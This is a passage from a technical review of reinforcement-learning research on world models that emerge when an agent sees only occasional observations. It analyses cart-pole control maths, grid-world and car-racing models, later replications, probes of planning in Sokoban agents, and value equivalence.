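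As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a replication or scaled-up version of these experiments. In the *NeurIPS-2019 Reproducibility Challenge*, researchers repeated papers from the conference where this one appeared, but none of the ten accepted reports covers it. Several later projects test agents that rarely see their surroundings, but on harder tasks and with different methods.

*Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) tests an agent called DeFog on three simulated robots and three Atari games. DeFog learns to reproduce good actions from recorded data and does not output predicted observations. When a frame is missing, the agent receives the last real one again, along with its age in steps. Its network also reads a stretch of past observations and actions. During training, the program hides frames at random. On recordings of an expert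 two-legged walker, DeFog's score barely fell with 80 per cent of frames missing, while two agents trained on complete data scored close to zero once more than 67 per cent were missing.

An agent that has a memory and trains with missing frames can act well on one frame in five without any model that generates observations. Acting well at a low peek probability is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned a world model, which affects how to interpret the 2019 scores.

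In *MEMBOT*, Noronha and Liang (2025) replaced missing observations with zeros on ten robot-arm tasks and gave the agent a memory network, trained partly to reconstruct observations. With half the observations missing, the agent kept 65 to 80 per cent of its peak performance, compared with 10 to 30 per cent for agents without this kind of memory. The cart-pole agent missed a larger share of its observations, but each observation in the robot tasks has about 39 numbers instead of five, and the agent is rewarded only for finishing the task.

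More frequent observations do not always help much. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) planned robot-arm movements towards distant goals using a model trained explicitly to predict. Acting purely on the model's predictions, the robot succeeded in 23 per cent of episodes. Replanning from new real observations raised this only to 30 per cent, because the robot planned just five steps ahead and the goals were much further away. Extending the planning horizon to the goal raised success to 47 per cent.

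## Which dynamics go unmodelled, and why does the agent still succeed?

Freeman and colleagues found a different gap in the world model for each of three tasks. The cart-pole models could swing the pole up but did not represent exactly where it balances. The grid-world models predicted the effect of moving in some directions and not others. The car-racing models mostly left out the car's forward motion unless a turn was in view. The agent still succeeded in each task, for different reasons. Many different controllers can balance the pole, a grid-world policy can favour the moves its model predicts well, and on a straight road forward motion hardly affects what the driver should do next.

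### Balancing with a model chosen at random

The argument about balancing starts from a simplified cart-pole. Freeman and colleagues assume a cart much heavier than the pole, and a pole that is nearly upright and moving slowly. The pole's motion then no longer depends on the cart's position, and its tilt $\theta$ obeys

$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g}{L}\,\theta + \frac{1}{ML}\,u, \qquad u = u_1\theta + u_2\dot\theta,$$

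where $g$ is gravity, $L$ the pole's length, $M$ the cart's mass and $u$ the push. The policy consists of two numbers, the gains $u_1$ and $u_2$, which set how hard to push for a given tilt and a given speed of tilting. The world model is the set of coefficients in the pole's equation. Freeman and colleagues drew these coefficients at random, solved for gains that steady the pole in the resulting model, and then applied the same gains to the real pole.

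With $g = L = M = 1$, the true equation is $\ddot\theta = \theta + u$. A model of the form $\ddot\theta = c\,\theta + u$ has the right physics when $c = 1$. The solutions behave like $e^{\lambda t}$, where the $\lambda$ are the eigenvalues of the controlled system, so the pole settles if every eigenvalue has a negative real part. An imaginary part only makes it sway as it settles. If the designer always picks the gains that put both eigenvalues at $-1$ in the model, those gains are $u_1 = -(c+1)$ and $u_2 = -2$.

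| Model's coefficient $c$ | Gains $(u_1, u_2)$ | Eigenvalues of the real pole | What the real pole does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (−4, −2) | −1 ± 1.41i | sways and settles |
| 1 (correct) | (−2, −2) | −1 and −1 | settles |
| 0.5 | (−1.5, −2) | −0.29 and −1.71 | settles slowly |
| −1 | (0, −2) | +0.41 and −2.41 | falls |

The models with $c = 3$ and $c = -1$ both miss the true coefficient by 2, so a forward-predictive loss gives them the same score. But the controller designed from $c = 3$ works, while the one designed from $c = -1$ drops the pole. A coefficient of $-1$ describes a pole that returns to upright by itself, as a hanging pole returns to the bottom, so a controller designed for it only has to damp the motion. Damping slows the real pole's fall but doesn't prevent it.

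This is what Freeman and colleagues mean by a model that is wrong in the right way. With this design rule, the real pole's eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2 + 2\lambda + c = 0$, so every model with $c > 0$ gives a working controller, however large its error. If $c$ comes from a distribution symmetric around zero, half of the models work. Freeman and colleagues also randomise the other three coefficients, and in their appendix they claim only that the probability of success is greater than zero.

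Balancing is forgiving because many controllers succeed at it. The real pole settles for any gains $u_1 < -1$ and $u_2 < 0$, so more than a fifth of gain pairs drawn at random from −10 to 10 balance it without a model.

The argument depends on correct assumptions built into the random models, which all have the form of a pole equation and in which the push acts on the pole exactly as it does in reality. If the push is reversed in the model, giving $\ddot\theta = 3\theta - u$, the same design rule produces gains of (4, 2). On the real pole, these gains give an eigenvalue of about $+3.45$, and the pole falls more than three times as fast as it would with no controller. This fits Freeman and colleagues' remark that the assumptions built into a model almost entirely determine how easy it is to find a good policy.

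Overestimating the instability is also safe only up to a point. The calculation assumes that the push changes continuously. If the policy instead acts 50 times a second on a half-metre pole, holding each push until the next step, the design rule fails once the model overstates the coefficient by a factor of about 44, because the pushes overshoot. The controller responds only to the pole, so after the gains (−4, −2) have brought a tilted pole upright, the cart keeps rolling at constant speed and eventually runs off the track.

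Treating the pole as light is a bigger simplification. Freeman and colleagues based their swing-up task closely on the one in *Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models*, by Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen, where the cart and the pole each weigh half a kilogram and the pole is 0.6 metres long. Ignoring the cart's slight friction, the task's equations of motion require a push of more than 9.82 newtons per radian of tilt to balance the pole. The textbook light-pole formula underestimates this threshold at 4.91, so a controller with a gain of −7 would balance the pole in the simplified model but drop it in the task itself.

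The policy in this example reads the tilt and its speed exactly. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman, 2018) shows, on another simple linear control problem, that reinforcement learning from partial observations can produce controllers with little margin for error. The margin for error in balancing therefore depends on what the policy can observe, and observational dropout withholds much of that information.

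### Easy to control is different from easy to predict

The motion of an upright pole is hard to predict because errors in the predicted tilt grow at every step. Lambert and colleagues found similar error curves on two simulated tasks, balancing a cart-pole and a four-rotor drone at an unstable point. Their models predicted the outcome of recorded actions, so no controller could respond to a drift.

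A hanging pole is easier to predict. Gravity pulls it back towards the bottom, so a small error in its angle swings back and forth without growing exponentially. But a hanging pole is the harder one to control, since no linear policy can swing it up. The two kinds of difficulty don't line up:

| Situation | What happens to a small prediction error | Which actions work |
|---|---|---|
| Pole hanging | oscillates | few: pushes must add energy at the right moments |
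| Pole upright | grows by roughly a tenth per step | many: any firm push towards the side it leans to |
| Straight road | hardly changes the image | many: keep the car on the road |
| Bend beyond the edge of the image | no model can know which way it goes | few: steer the right way in time |

A worst-case error formula does not account for differences between regions of a task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which a one-step error of $\varepsilon$ can grow roughly like $\varepsilon L^H/(L-1)$ after $H$ steps, where $L$ is the largest factor by which the dynamics can stretch a small difference in one step. Because a single $L$ has to cover the whole task, the upright region of a cart-pole inflates the error estimate for the entire swing, even though control is least demanding there.

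PILCO, the algorithm that learned a physical swing-up from seconds of data, gives little weight to states that are hard to predict. Its forecasts include their own uncertainty, and when it can't predict a distant state, the forecast there becomes so broad that the policy hardly affects the expected cost. Gal and colleagues write that PILCO then optimises the policy only on the states it can predict well. A model trained by observational dropout can instead leave out whatever is easy to control, whether or not it is predictable.

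### How often does a balancing agent need to look?

The random-model argument covers only the case where the model helps to choose a controller, which then sees the real pole at every moment. Under observational dropout the model must also replace the missing observations, and a badly wrong model is much worse at this than at helping to choose a controller.

If the agent sees a slightly tilted pole once and then acts only on the output of the model with $c = 3$ or $c = -1$, the simulated pole settles but the real pole falls. With $c = 3$ the pushes are too strong, and the pole falls to the side opposite its starting tilt, with a tilt that approaches $0.75\,e^{t}$ times the starting tilt. With $c = -1$ the pushes are too weak, and the pole falls to the side it was already leaning towards, by the same amount, so the two models are equally bad substitutes for the sensors.

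The model with $c = 3$ can still keep a half-metre pole up at 50 steps a second if the agent gets a real observation at least every 13 steps or so. But an agent with no model, which repeats its last push until the next observation, can go 12 steps between observations. This supports Freeman and colleagues' explanation of the cart-pole omission, which is that an agent needs only occasional observations to keep the pole balanced, so its world model needn't predict that phase accurately. By this calculation, an agent with evenly spaced observations would need hardly any model.

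In the experiments, the agent received real observations at random. At a peek probability of 10 per cent, 28 per cent of these observations are followed by 12 or more blind steps. One such stretch does not necessarily topple the pole, because the next observation may come while the pole is still recoverable. Success depends on how often these stretches become very long.

The earlier estimate, that the average error has no finite limit below a peek probability of about 8 per cent, has a counterpart in control engineers' work on radio links that lose sensor readings at random. Censi (2009), in *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations*, gives a short proof for a system with one variable, in which errors grow by a factor $a > 1$ per step. The average *squared* error, which gives long blind stretches more weight, requires more frequent looks than the average error.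 The minimum peek probabilities are

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{a} \quad\text{(average error)}, \qquad p > 1 - \frac{1}{a^2} \quad\text{(average squared error)}.$$

*Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) extends the squared-error result to most systems with several variables. The threshold depends only on the fastest-growing error, not on the amount of noise. It applies even to an estimator that knows the dynamics exactly, provided there is some noise. In the swing-up simulation, errors in the learned model act as the noise.

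The thresholds for an upright pole vary a good deal with its physics and with the step length, which Freeman and colleagues' paper does not give.

| Pole and step rate | Error growth per step | Minimum $p$, average error | Minimum $p$, average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-metre pole, light, 50 steps a second | 1.09 | 8% | 16% |
| Pole described by Gal and colleagues, 50 a second | 1.13 | 12% | 22% |
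| Same pole, 100 a second | 1.06 | 6% | 12% |

Freeman and colleagues' agent still solved the task about half the time at a 5 per cent observation rate, which is below all of these thresholds. This can happen because, as Censi points out, errors settle into a stable long-run distribution at every observation rate, even where their average is infinite. The infinite average comes from rare, very long blind stretches, and the usual error can remain small. An agent below the threshold will therefore do well in most stretches but occasionally lose control of the pole.

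### Did the cart-pole model really skip the easy part?

Freeman and colleagues state that the world model "only learns the *difficult* part of the real world", meaning the swing-up. Their evidence is how policies behave inside the learned models. In one model trained at $p = 5\%$, the best policy swings the pole up and balances it at a slant, while in other models it can balance the pole only briefly. They do not report the model's prediction accuracy separately for swing-up and balancing.

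The same behaviour could appear if the model were equally inaccurate everywhere, because small errors affect balancing more than the swing-up. Suppose the model's angular acceleration is always too high by 2 radians per second squared. In Gal and colleagues' physics, gravity accelerates a horizontal pole at about 25, so the error is modest for most of the swing. Near the top, where gravity's effect is almost zero, the same error moves the balance point by about three degrees, so one would expect the pole to balance at a slant even if training had favoured neither phase.

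A direct test would record real trajectories of the trained agent, give the world model the true state and action at every step, and compare its prediction with the true next state. It would then group the errors by phase: pole below the horizontal, pole rising through the upper half, and pole close to upright. The variables would need to be scaled because position is in metres and angle is in radians. Lambert and colleagues rescale every variable to the range 0 to 1. The test should also include a network of the same size, trained on the same trajectories with a forward-predictive loss. Much of that network's training data would come from near the top, where a successful agent spends most of its time. If the claim is right, the reward-trained model should do relatively worse than this network near the top and relatively better during the swing.

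Large errors near the top would show that the model is inaccurate there, but not whether the inaccuracy affects the score. To test that, researchers could replace the model's output with the last real observation in one phase at a time and record the score. If the policy needs the model only for the swing-up, the replacement should lower the score slightly when the pole is upright and much more when it is swinging up. Freeman and colleagues released their code, so the experiment is feasible.

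It would also help to know how much of the tolerance for missing observations has to be learned. *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) removed observations at random only at test time, from simulated running and walking robots that had never trained that way. Running the same test on a cart-pole policy trained with full vision would show how much of the tolerance comes from ordinary feedback control and how much from observational dropout.

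### Two directions out of four

The evidence from the grid world is more direct, because Freeman and colleagues compared the model's predictions with what actually happened. For each direction of movement, they took 1,000 random transitions and measured how well the model's output correlated with the true next observation in each cell of the agent's window. They plotted these correlations as maps, with bright cells where prediction and observation agreed.

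In a convolutional model that the paper describes as typical, trained at $p = 75\%$, only the maps for moving down and right were clearly predictive. In those maps, the newly visible row or column was dark, as it should be. The model had no reliable map for moving up or left. One reviewer, in the reports published by NeurIPS (2019), took these maps as a sign that the learned model was "only vaguely related to ground-truth prediction".

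Freeman and colleagues call the two directions "sufficient" but do not explain why. The high peek probability is probably part of the reason. At 75 per cent, the agent receives a generated observation only one time in four. If it moved equally often in all directions, it would act on an unreliable prediction in one step out of eight.

The policy may also have adapted to its model. Apples and fires are scattered at random, so no direction is better than another, and a policy that moves mostly down and right passes as many new squares as any other until it reaches a wall. Combining down and right also avoids revisiting squares, whereas an agent that moved only left and right would keep crossing a row it had already stripped of apples. Since the optimiser changes the policy and the model together, an early accident could reinforce itself. If the model happens to predict rightward moves slightly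 better, those moves earn more reward, the policy makes more of them, and the accuracy of rightward predictions then has more effect on the score.

But the agent can't keep moving down and right, because the grid is 12 squares wide and an episode can last up to 100 steps. After about 20 such moves it is in a corner and must stay put or go back the other way, perhaps only when it has a real observation. Freeman and colleagues do not report how often their agents moved in each direction. Counting these moves separately for steps with real and generated observations would show whether the policy avoids the moves its model can't predict. If different training runs settled on different pairs of directions, that would be good evidence that the preference arose by chance and then reinforced itself, since the task gives no reason to prefer one pair.

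Another test would replace the learned model with a perfect shift map for all four directions and leave the policy unchanged. A clear rise in the score would mean that modelling two directions was adequate but the policy could do better with all four. No rise would suggest that the policy had organised its behaviour around those two.

### A car that seems to stand still

On the race track, Freeman and colleagues found that their model tended to ignore the car's forward motion unless it predicted or observed a turn. It tracked the car's small sideways movements relative to the road and attempted to predict upcoming curves.

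On a straight road, forward motion barely affects a driver's next action. If the car is in the middle of the lane and pointing along it, the right action is the same ten metres further on. Sideways drift matters immediately because it calls for steering. Once a bend comes into view, forward motion matters too, because it determines when to turn the wheel. The omission of forward motion therefore fits the policy's needs closely, more so than the missing directions in the grid world, which the policy may have had to work around.

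The car-racing model may instead leave out forward motion on a straight road because the image barely changes there. The model predicts changes in the 16 numbers that represent the image, so it can do well with an output near zero. A model trained with a forward-predictive loss might leave out the same motion, since the omission would barely increase its loss. To tell whether reward training is the cause, one could measure how much the 16 numbers change on a straight and compare the reward-trained model with a predictive model of the same size. If the numbers do change and only the predictive model predicts the changes, then training on reward caused the omission.

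### When an omission would be fatal

All three omissions are harmless only because the agent receives the next real observation before the error does damage. Omitting a rare hazard would not be harmless if a single mistake could cause immediate damage, and training from reward gives little protection against such a hazard.

Suppose one race track in 1,000 has a patch of oil that ends the run and loses all of the roughly 800 points a competent driver earns. Failing to predict the skid then lowers the score by an average of 0.8 points per episode. Each agent drives four episodes per generation, so it has a 0.4 per cent chance of meeting the oil. A good driver's score in this game varies by about 74 points between tracks, so an average over four episodes is uncertain by about 37 points. The optimiser would need a very large number of episodes to detect a difference of 0.8. A forward-predictive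 loss is also weak on rare events, but it penalises the missed skid whenever the skid is in the data, even if the skid didn't lower the score. Engineers can also add more skids to the data, whereas observational dropout responds only to the score.

Long stretches without observations are dangerous even when no rare events occur. Swinging the pole up and balancing it are parts of one continuous task, and the pole is most sensitive to errors during balancing, the phase the model is supposed to neglect. Under observational dropout, the agent can't request an observation when the pole begins to lean.

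## Is what emerges a model of the world or only a memory?

In cart-pole, what emerges is at least partly a model of the world, because a new policy trained entirely inside one of the frozen models could then swing up the real pole. In the grid world, whether a model emerges depends on the network's design, and the output of the fully connected models has no visible relation to the real grid. The evidence from car racing is weaker than it first looks. Later work on a box-pushing game shows that a recurrent network trained only on reward can contain parts of a model, so a network can be both a model and a memory.

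### The recurrent-network objection

A recurrent network has a memory, called its *hidden state*, which it updates at every step and uses to compute its next output. One reviewer of the paper by Freeman and colleagues objected that if the policy is expressive enough to tell real observations from generated ones, the "model" need not predict anything. The policy and model together would then be just a recurrent policy.

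The equations support the reviewer. A recurrent policy with hidden state $h$ follows

$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t, o_{t+1}), \qquad a_t = g(h_t),$$

and an agent under observational dropout follows

$$h_{t+1} = \begin{cases} o_{t+1} & \text{with probability } p,\\ M(h_t, a_t) & \text{with probability } 1-p, \end{cases} \qquad a_t = \pi(h_t).$$

The internal observation is therefore a hidden state, though a poor one. It holds 5, 16 or 50 numbers, depending on the task, and every real observation overwrites it, so the agent can't remember anything from before the latest one.

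Such a memory could hold something other than a prediction. The agent receives no new information between observations, and both networks are deterministic, so the last real observation determines every action until the next one. A model that predicts the cart accurately will produce a good series of pushes, but so will a model that stores a routine, such as eight pushes to the left and then five to the right, and tracks its place in the routine with values that only its own policy can interpret. If both models produce the same pushes, they earn the same reward, so the optimiser does not favour the accurate one.

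To use a code like this, the policy has to recognise which observations are generated. The model could mark them with combinations of values that never occur in real observations. In the grid world, no square ever holds both an apple and a fire, so the model could put both on one square. In cart-pole, if the five inputs include the sine and cosine of the angle, their squares always add up to one in real observations, so the model could generate values whose squares don't.

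Freeman and colleagues relied on small policies to prevent this. The cart-pole policy has only 71 weights and must also handle real observations, which plausibly leaves it little capacity for a second way of interpreting its input. However, they did not measure how much a policy of that size could decode.

Freeman and colleagues also gave their own counter-example from the grid world, where the policy was much larger. The fully connected models "reliably learned completely uninterpretable transition maps", although their agents scored nearly as well as the others. The researchers compared this to a recurrent network whose hidden state is useful but hard to interpret.

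But an uninterpretable output may not be a code, because the policy may have learned to ignore it and wait for the next real observation. Replacing the output with random values would test this, since the score should fall only if the policy was using the output. The maps could also miss a real prediction, because they compare each output cell only with the same cell of the true observation. If a model consistently put the contents of one cell in another, its maps would look like noise even though its output contained all the information.

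### What would count as a model

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose criteria for deciding whether a network has learned a world model. They look inside the network because good behaviour is not enough to show that it has. For example, a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, and they see little point in saying that it has a model of the game.

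By their definition, a network contains a world model if a simple function, usually a linear one, recovers a simplified description of the world from the network's internal values. To rule out trivial cases, they also require that the description be harder to recover from the network's input, which makes the model "learned", and from its output, which makes it "emergent". The model is "causal" if it also determines some aspect of what the network does.

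The second of these conditions matters for observational dropout. Just after a real observation, the agent's internal observation describes the world perfectly, but only because the input did. A more direct test of the model is therefore possible late in a blind stretch, by checking whether a linear function of the internal observation gives the pole's true tilt 10 or 20 steps after the last real observation, and whether it does so better than a linear function of that last observation. Freeman and colleagues instead tested whether a model is useful to another policy.

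Li and colleagues restrict their criteria to representing the current state and leave the effects of actions to future work. An agent that has to act without current observations needs to represent both the state and how its actions change it.

### Training a new policy inside the frozen model

Freeman and colleagues froze the cart-pole world model, discarded the policy trained with it, and trained a new policy from scratch inside the model. Each output of the model became its next input, with no real observations to correct it, a setting they call "open loop" in the web version of the paper. They then ran the new policy on the real cart-pole. They repeated the experiment ten times for each peek probability and averaged each score over 100 episodes.

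A private code should fail this test, because a new policy could learn the code inside the model but would then perform poorly on the real cart, where observations are ordinary.

The test is also harder than joint training because the reward now has to come from the model's own output, so a policy can score well by exploiting the model's errors. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes such failures to policies that reach states far from the model's training data, where the model is usually wrong. An emergent model should be especially vulnerable, because training fitted it to one family of policies and a new policy with random weights starts outside that family.

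Models trained at peek probabilities of about 3 to 5 per cent performed best. On this task, an average score above about 300 means the agent swings the pole up and balances it briefly. Below that, it typically swings the pole round and round or drives off the screen. Freeman and colleagues compared the best emergent model with conventional models trained to predict the next observation.

| World model in which the new policy trained | Hidden units | Score on the real cart-pole |
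|---|---|---|
| Best emergent model | 120 in the main text, 30 in the appendix | 593 ± 24 |
| Forward-predictive model | 120 | 274 ± 122 |
| Forward-predictive model | 1,200 | 430 ± 15 |

The comparison favours the emergent model because 593 is the best result from roughly 120 runs, ten at each of about a dozen peek probabilities, while the other two are ordinary results. If the ±122 describes the spread between separately trained policies, and their scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 120 runs with the small predictive model would be expected to score about $274 + 2.56 \times 122 \approx 586$, almost the same as 593. Freeman and colleagues do not explain what the ± figures measure, so this calculation shows only that choosing the best run could by itself account for the gap.

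They also write that the advantage "goes away" when the predictive model is ten times as wide, but the table shows the best emergent model still ahead by 163 points. The statement makes more sense if they were comparing the wider predictive model with typical emergent models.

It is also uncertain whether the emergent model had 120 hidden units, in which case the first two rows compare networks of equal size, or 30, in which case it beat a network four times as wide. The models also learned from different data: the predictive models used an unreported number of transitions recorded while a model-free agent was learning the task, whereas joint training of the emergent models used about 61 million episodes.

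An emergent model might still have an advantage, because at peek probabilities of 3 to 5 per cent it has to guide a policy through blind stretches that average 19 to 32 steps. A one-step loss never tests a model on its own output. But the larger predictive model reached 430 with a one-step loss, so a model can be usable without training on long blind stretches.

The models trained at high peek probabilities serve as a control because they had the same design and optimiser as the successful models. New policies trained inside them mostly failed, which suggests that the cart-pole format alone does not make a model useful. The successful models had learned something about the cart that a different policy could use.

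What the models had learned was still incomplete. Freeman and colleagues write that even the most successful transferred policies balance the real pole only briefly. This is hard to reconcile with a score of 593, since a score above 500 in their joint-training experiments meant balancing most of the time. A good score also does not mean that the model is accurate, because the results with random models for balancing showed that a policy can transfer from a model with badly wrong physics.

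### A less accurate simulator can teach more

A poor transfer score is even harder to interpret. In *Dropout's Dream Land*, Wellmer and Kwok (2021) trained controllers entirely inside learned simulators of the car-racing and fireball games, then tested them in the real games. The simulators had an ordinary forward-predictive loss, so they were clearly models of the games.

This method uses standard dropout, which switches off network units instead of hiding observations. Wellmer and Kwok used it while training the simulator and left it on while training the controller, switching off a new random set of units at every step. The controller therefore faced a slightly different simulator at each step and could not rely on the errors of any one version.

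| Car racing: where the controller trained | Score in the real game |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learned simulator | 388 ± 157 |
| Simulator trained with dropout, then used without it | −36 ± 20 |
| Ordinary simulator with slight noise added to its output | 442 ± 171 |
| Two separate simulators, switching between episodes | 402 ± 142 |
| Simulator with dropout in both stages | 610 ± 267 |

A random policy scored −53, and an expert trained directly in the real game scored 885. In the fireball game, the gain was smaller, from 849 to 933 time steps. Each figure comes from a single best controller, so the ± values reflect variation between episodes, not between training runs.

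Wellmer and Kwok got better controllers from a less accurate simulator. On a version of the racing game with a fixed reward per tile, the simulator trained with dropout had a higher prediction error on new data than the ordinary one (a loss of 3.57 against 3.10), and leaving dropout on after training increased the error further. Yet the controllers did better in the real game as the dropout rate rose, up to somewhere between 10 and 20 per cent. Higher rates probably changed the task too much.

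A simulator that has learned a good deal about a game can still produce a useless controller, as the score of −36 shows. Some of the emergent cart-pole models that failed the transfer test may likewise have captured the swing-up reasonably well but contained an error that the new policy exploited. Training the new policies in randomly perturbed copies of the frozen models would show how many of the failures had this cause.

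### Reading the car-racing model's hidden units

For car racing, Freeman and colleagues tested the world model's internal features instead of its predictions. They froze the model and trained a new linear policy that computed steering, acceleration and brake as weighted sums of the model's ten hidden unit activations. They trained five such policies with different random seeds at each peek probability.

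The best policy scored 873 ± 71, lower than Ha and Schmidhuber's agent (906 ± 21) and another system whose developers evolved the model and policy together (903 ± 72). It scored lower even though this comparison, too, was between the best of many runs and ordinary results.

The result shows that the hidden units contain the information needed to drive, but not that they contain a model of the road. The jointly trained policy also passes the 16 image numbers through ten hidden units and then takes weighted sums, so the linear policy has the same structure as an ordinary driving policy, with the world model supplying the first layer. If the "model" were an extension of the controller, as Togelius suspected of the evolved predictors from 2007, its hidden units would hold features useful for steering and would easily pass this test.

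The features also lack a baseline. Gaier and Ha's best network scored 893 using the same 16-number image code, so that code already makes good driving possible. Comparing against a linear policy that reads the code directly, or one that reads ten hidden units with random weights, would show how much the trained model added.

### Why a middling peek probability works best

On average, the linear policies scored highest with models trained at a peek probability of about 40 per cent, though this figure is approximate because each setting had only five seeds. For cart-pole, the most reusable models were trained at 3 to 5 per cent. In the grid world, convolutional models trained near 50 per cent were the most likely to predict movement accurately.

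The optimiser improves the model only if changing its weights changes the reward. At high peek probabilities, the policy can tolerate the occasional bad observation. At very low ones, the car leaves the road almost regardless of what the model predicts. A better model noticeably increases the reward only between these extremes.

This fits a pattern that Freeman and colleagues observed in cart-pole and car racing. The best models for reuse were trained at roughly the peek probability where joint-training scores begin to fall.

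The best setting also depends on how far ahead the world can be predicted, which is probably why it was much lower for the deterministic cart-pole than for a car on a random track.

### Planning inside a model-free agent

According to *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026), the hidden state of a recurrent policy can track how much the expected future cost would change if the state of the world changed slightly. Such a memory records which changes in the world matter for the task, so it is not an arbitrary code, even though it does not predict the next observation. This weakens the reviewer's objection, which assumes that a recurrent network is something different from a model.

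Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planning inside an agent with no separate world model. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent's recurrent network updates its hidden state three times before each move, and its layers have the same 8×8 layout as the board. After 250 million steps of training on reward, the agent solved 97.3 per cent of new levels.

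Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. This definition doesn't require an explicit model. They tested for planning in three ways.

First, they trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a network's internal values. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would push a box off it later in the game, and in which direction. For upward pushes, probes that read a 3×3 patch of the last layer had an F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) of about 0.92, compared with 0.40 for probes that read the same patch of the board. The network therefore held information about its future moves that a linear probe could not get from the same patch of the board.

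Second, they made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes. During these steps, the plans decoded by the probes became steadily better at predicting what the agent later did. In individual levels, the plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes abandoned a blocked route for a longer one.

Third, they changed the plan. In levels with a short route and a long one, they added the probe's "never" direction to the network's activations along the short route, and the direction for the desired move at the start of the long route. When the agent only had to walk the long route, it did so in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on the layer. Random changes of similar size worked in about 30 per cent. When the agent had to push a box along the route, the plan changes worked in 56 to 81 per cent of attempts and the random ones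 in 4 to 32 per cent.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then examined the weights of the same kind of network. They found that certain parts of the hidden state, which they call path channels, represent moves in particular directions. The weights connecting these channels extend a planned path by one square in the direction of the move, and negative values at walls and other obstacles stop the path. The researchers describe these as "some components of a transition model". Erasing the stored contents of 59 path channels at each step reduced the agent's solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent.

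Taufeeque and colleagues also show why a probe alone is weak evidence. Earlier probes gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. Attempts to change the agent's movement through such a probe succeeded 21 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent when the team changed the path channels directly.

The rule in those weights resembles the one in the convolutional grid-world model, where an action shifts the contents of the window by one cell. Freeman and colleagues put the rule in a separate network whose output they could inspect, whereas in Sokoban it developed within the policy's own memory. The reasons for learning it also differ, since the Sokoban agent sees the whole board at every step and so needs to predict the results of possible moves but not fill in missing observations.

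It is unclear how far this extends, because Sokoban has simple local rules and the network's layout matches the board. Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of planning in a network without recurrence, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) provides broader evidence by extracting accurate world models from the value estimates of agents that learned many goals.

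The Sokoban methods could also settle the case of the fully connected grid-world model. Researchers could train a linear probe to recover the true next window from the model's 50 outputs, which could reveal a scrambled prediction that the correlation maps missed. They could then alter the outputs in the direction the probe associates with a fire on the next square. If the agent turned away, its policy would be using the outputs as a description of the grid.

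## What must a model get right to be good enough for planning?

A world model can be useful for planning even if its output looks nothing like the real environment, so planners need a standard other than resemblance. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm et al., 2020) proposes one for agents that plan by estimating values. Such an agent loses nothing if its model gives the same value estimates as the real environment, even if the model predicts the wrong next states. This helps explain how planners such as MuZero can work with models that never predict observations. The principle only partly covers observational dropout, because that method sets no condition on values.

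### Values and the Bellman operator

The value of a state under a policy $\pi$, written $v_\pi(s)$, is the average return of an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. A *value function* gives this number for every state. Planning methods usually compute it by repeated correction. They start from any guess $v$ and replace the guess for each state with the reward of one step plus the discounted guess for the state where that step leads:

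$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\big], \qquad A \sim \pi(\cdot\mid s),\quad S' \sim T(\cdot\mid s,A).$$

This rule is the *Bellman operator* for $\pi$, and applying it once is a Bellman update. Each update multiplies the largest error in the guess by at most $\gamma$, so repeated updates converge to $v_\pi$ from any starting point.

An example in the appendix to a paper by Grimm and colleagues has three states. The agent earns one point whenever it arrives in state 1, where it chooses between two actions. Every action in states 2 and 3 leads directly back to state 1.

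| Action in state 1 | Chance of staying in state 1 | Chance of state 2 | Chance of state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the agent always chooses a. State 1 is then worth 7.06, and states 2 and 3 are each worth 7.35, slightly more because the next point is certain. An update leaves these values unchanged. For state 1, it gives $0.6 \times (1 + 0.9 \times 7.06) + 0.4 \times 0.9 \times 7.35 = 7.06$. If the agent always chooses b, state 1 is worth 6.10, so a is the better action.

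A learned model consists of estimated rewards and transition probabilities. Substituting these for the real ones in the Bellman operator gives the model's own operator, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. A value-based planner uses the model only to compute updates with this operator, so an error in the model matters only if it changes an update the planner performs.

### Two next states with the same value

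Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ if they give the same updates:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

The functions in $\mathcal{V}$ can be any assignment of numbers to states, including the rough estimates a planner computes before reaching its final answer. They need not be the true values of any policy.

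In the three-state example, states 2 and 3 have the same value, so a model can confuse them without changing the update. The table shows the update for action b in state 1, using the values above, under the true probabilities and three wrong models. Distance is the earlier measure of model error, from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap.

| Predicted chances of states 1, 2 and 3 | Distance from the truth | Update for action b |
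|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 (true) | 0 | 6.91 |
| 0.4, 0.0, 0.6 | 0.2 | 6.91 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 0.4 | 6.91 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.1 | 6.99 |

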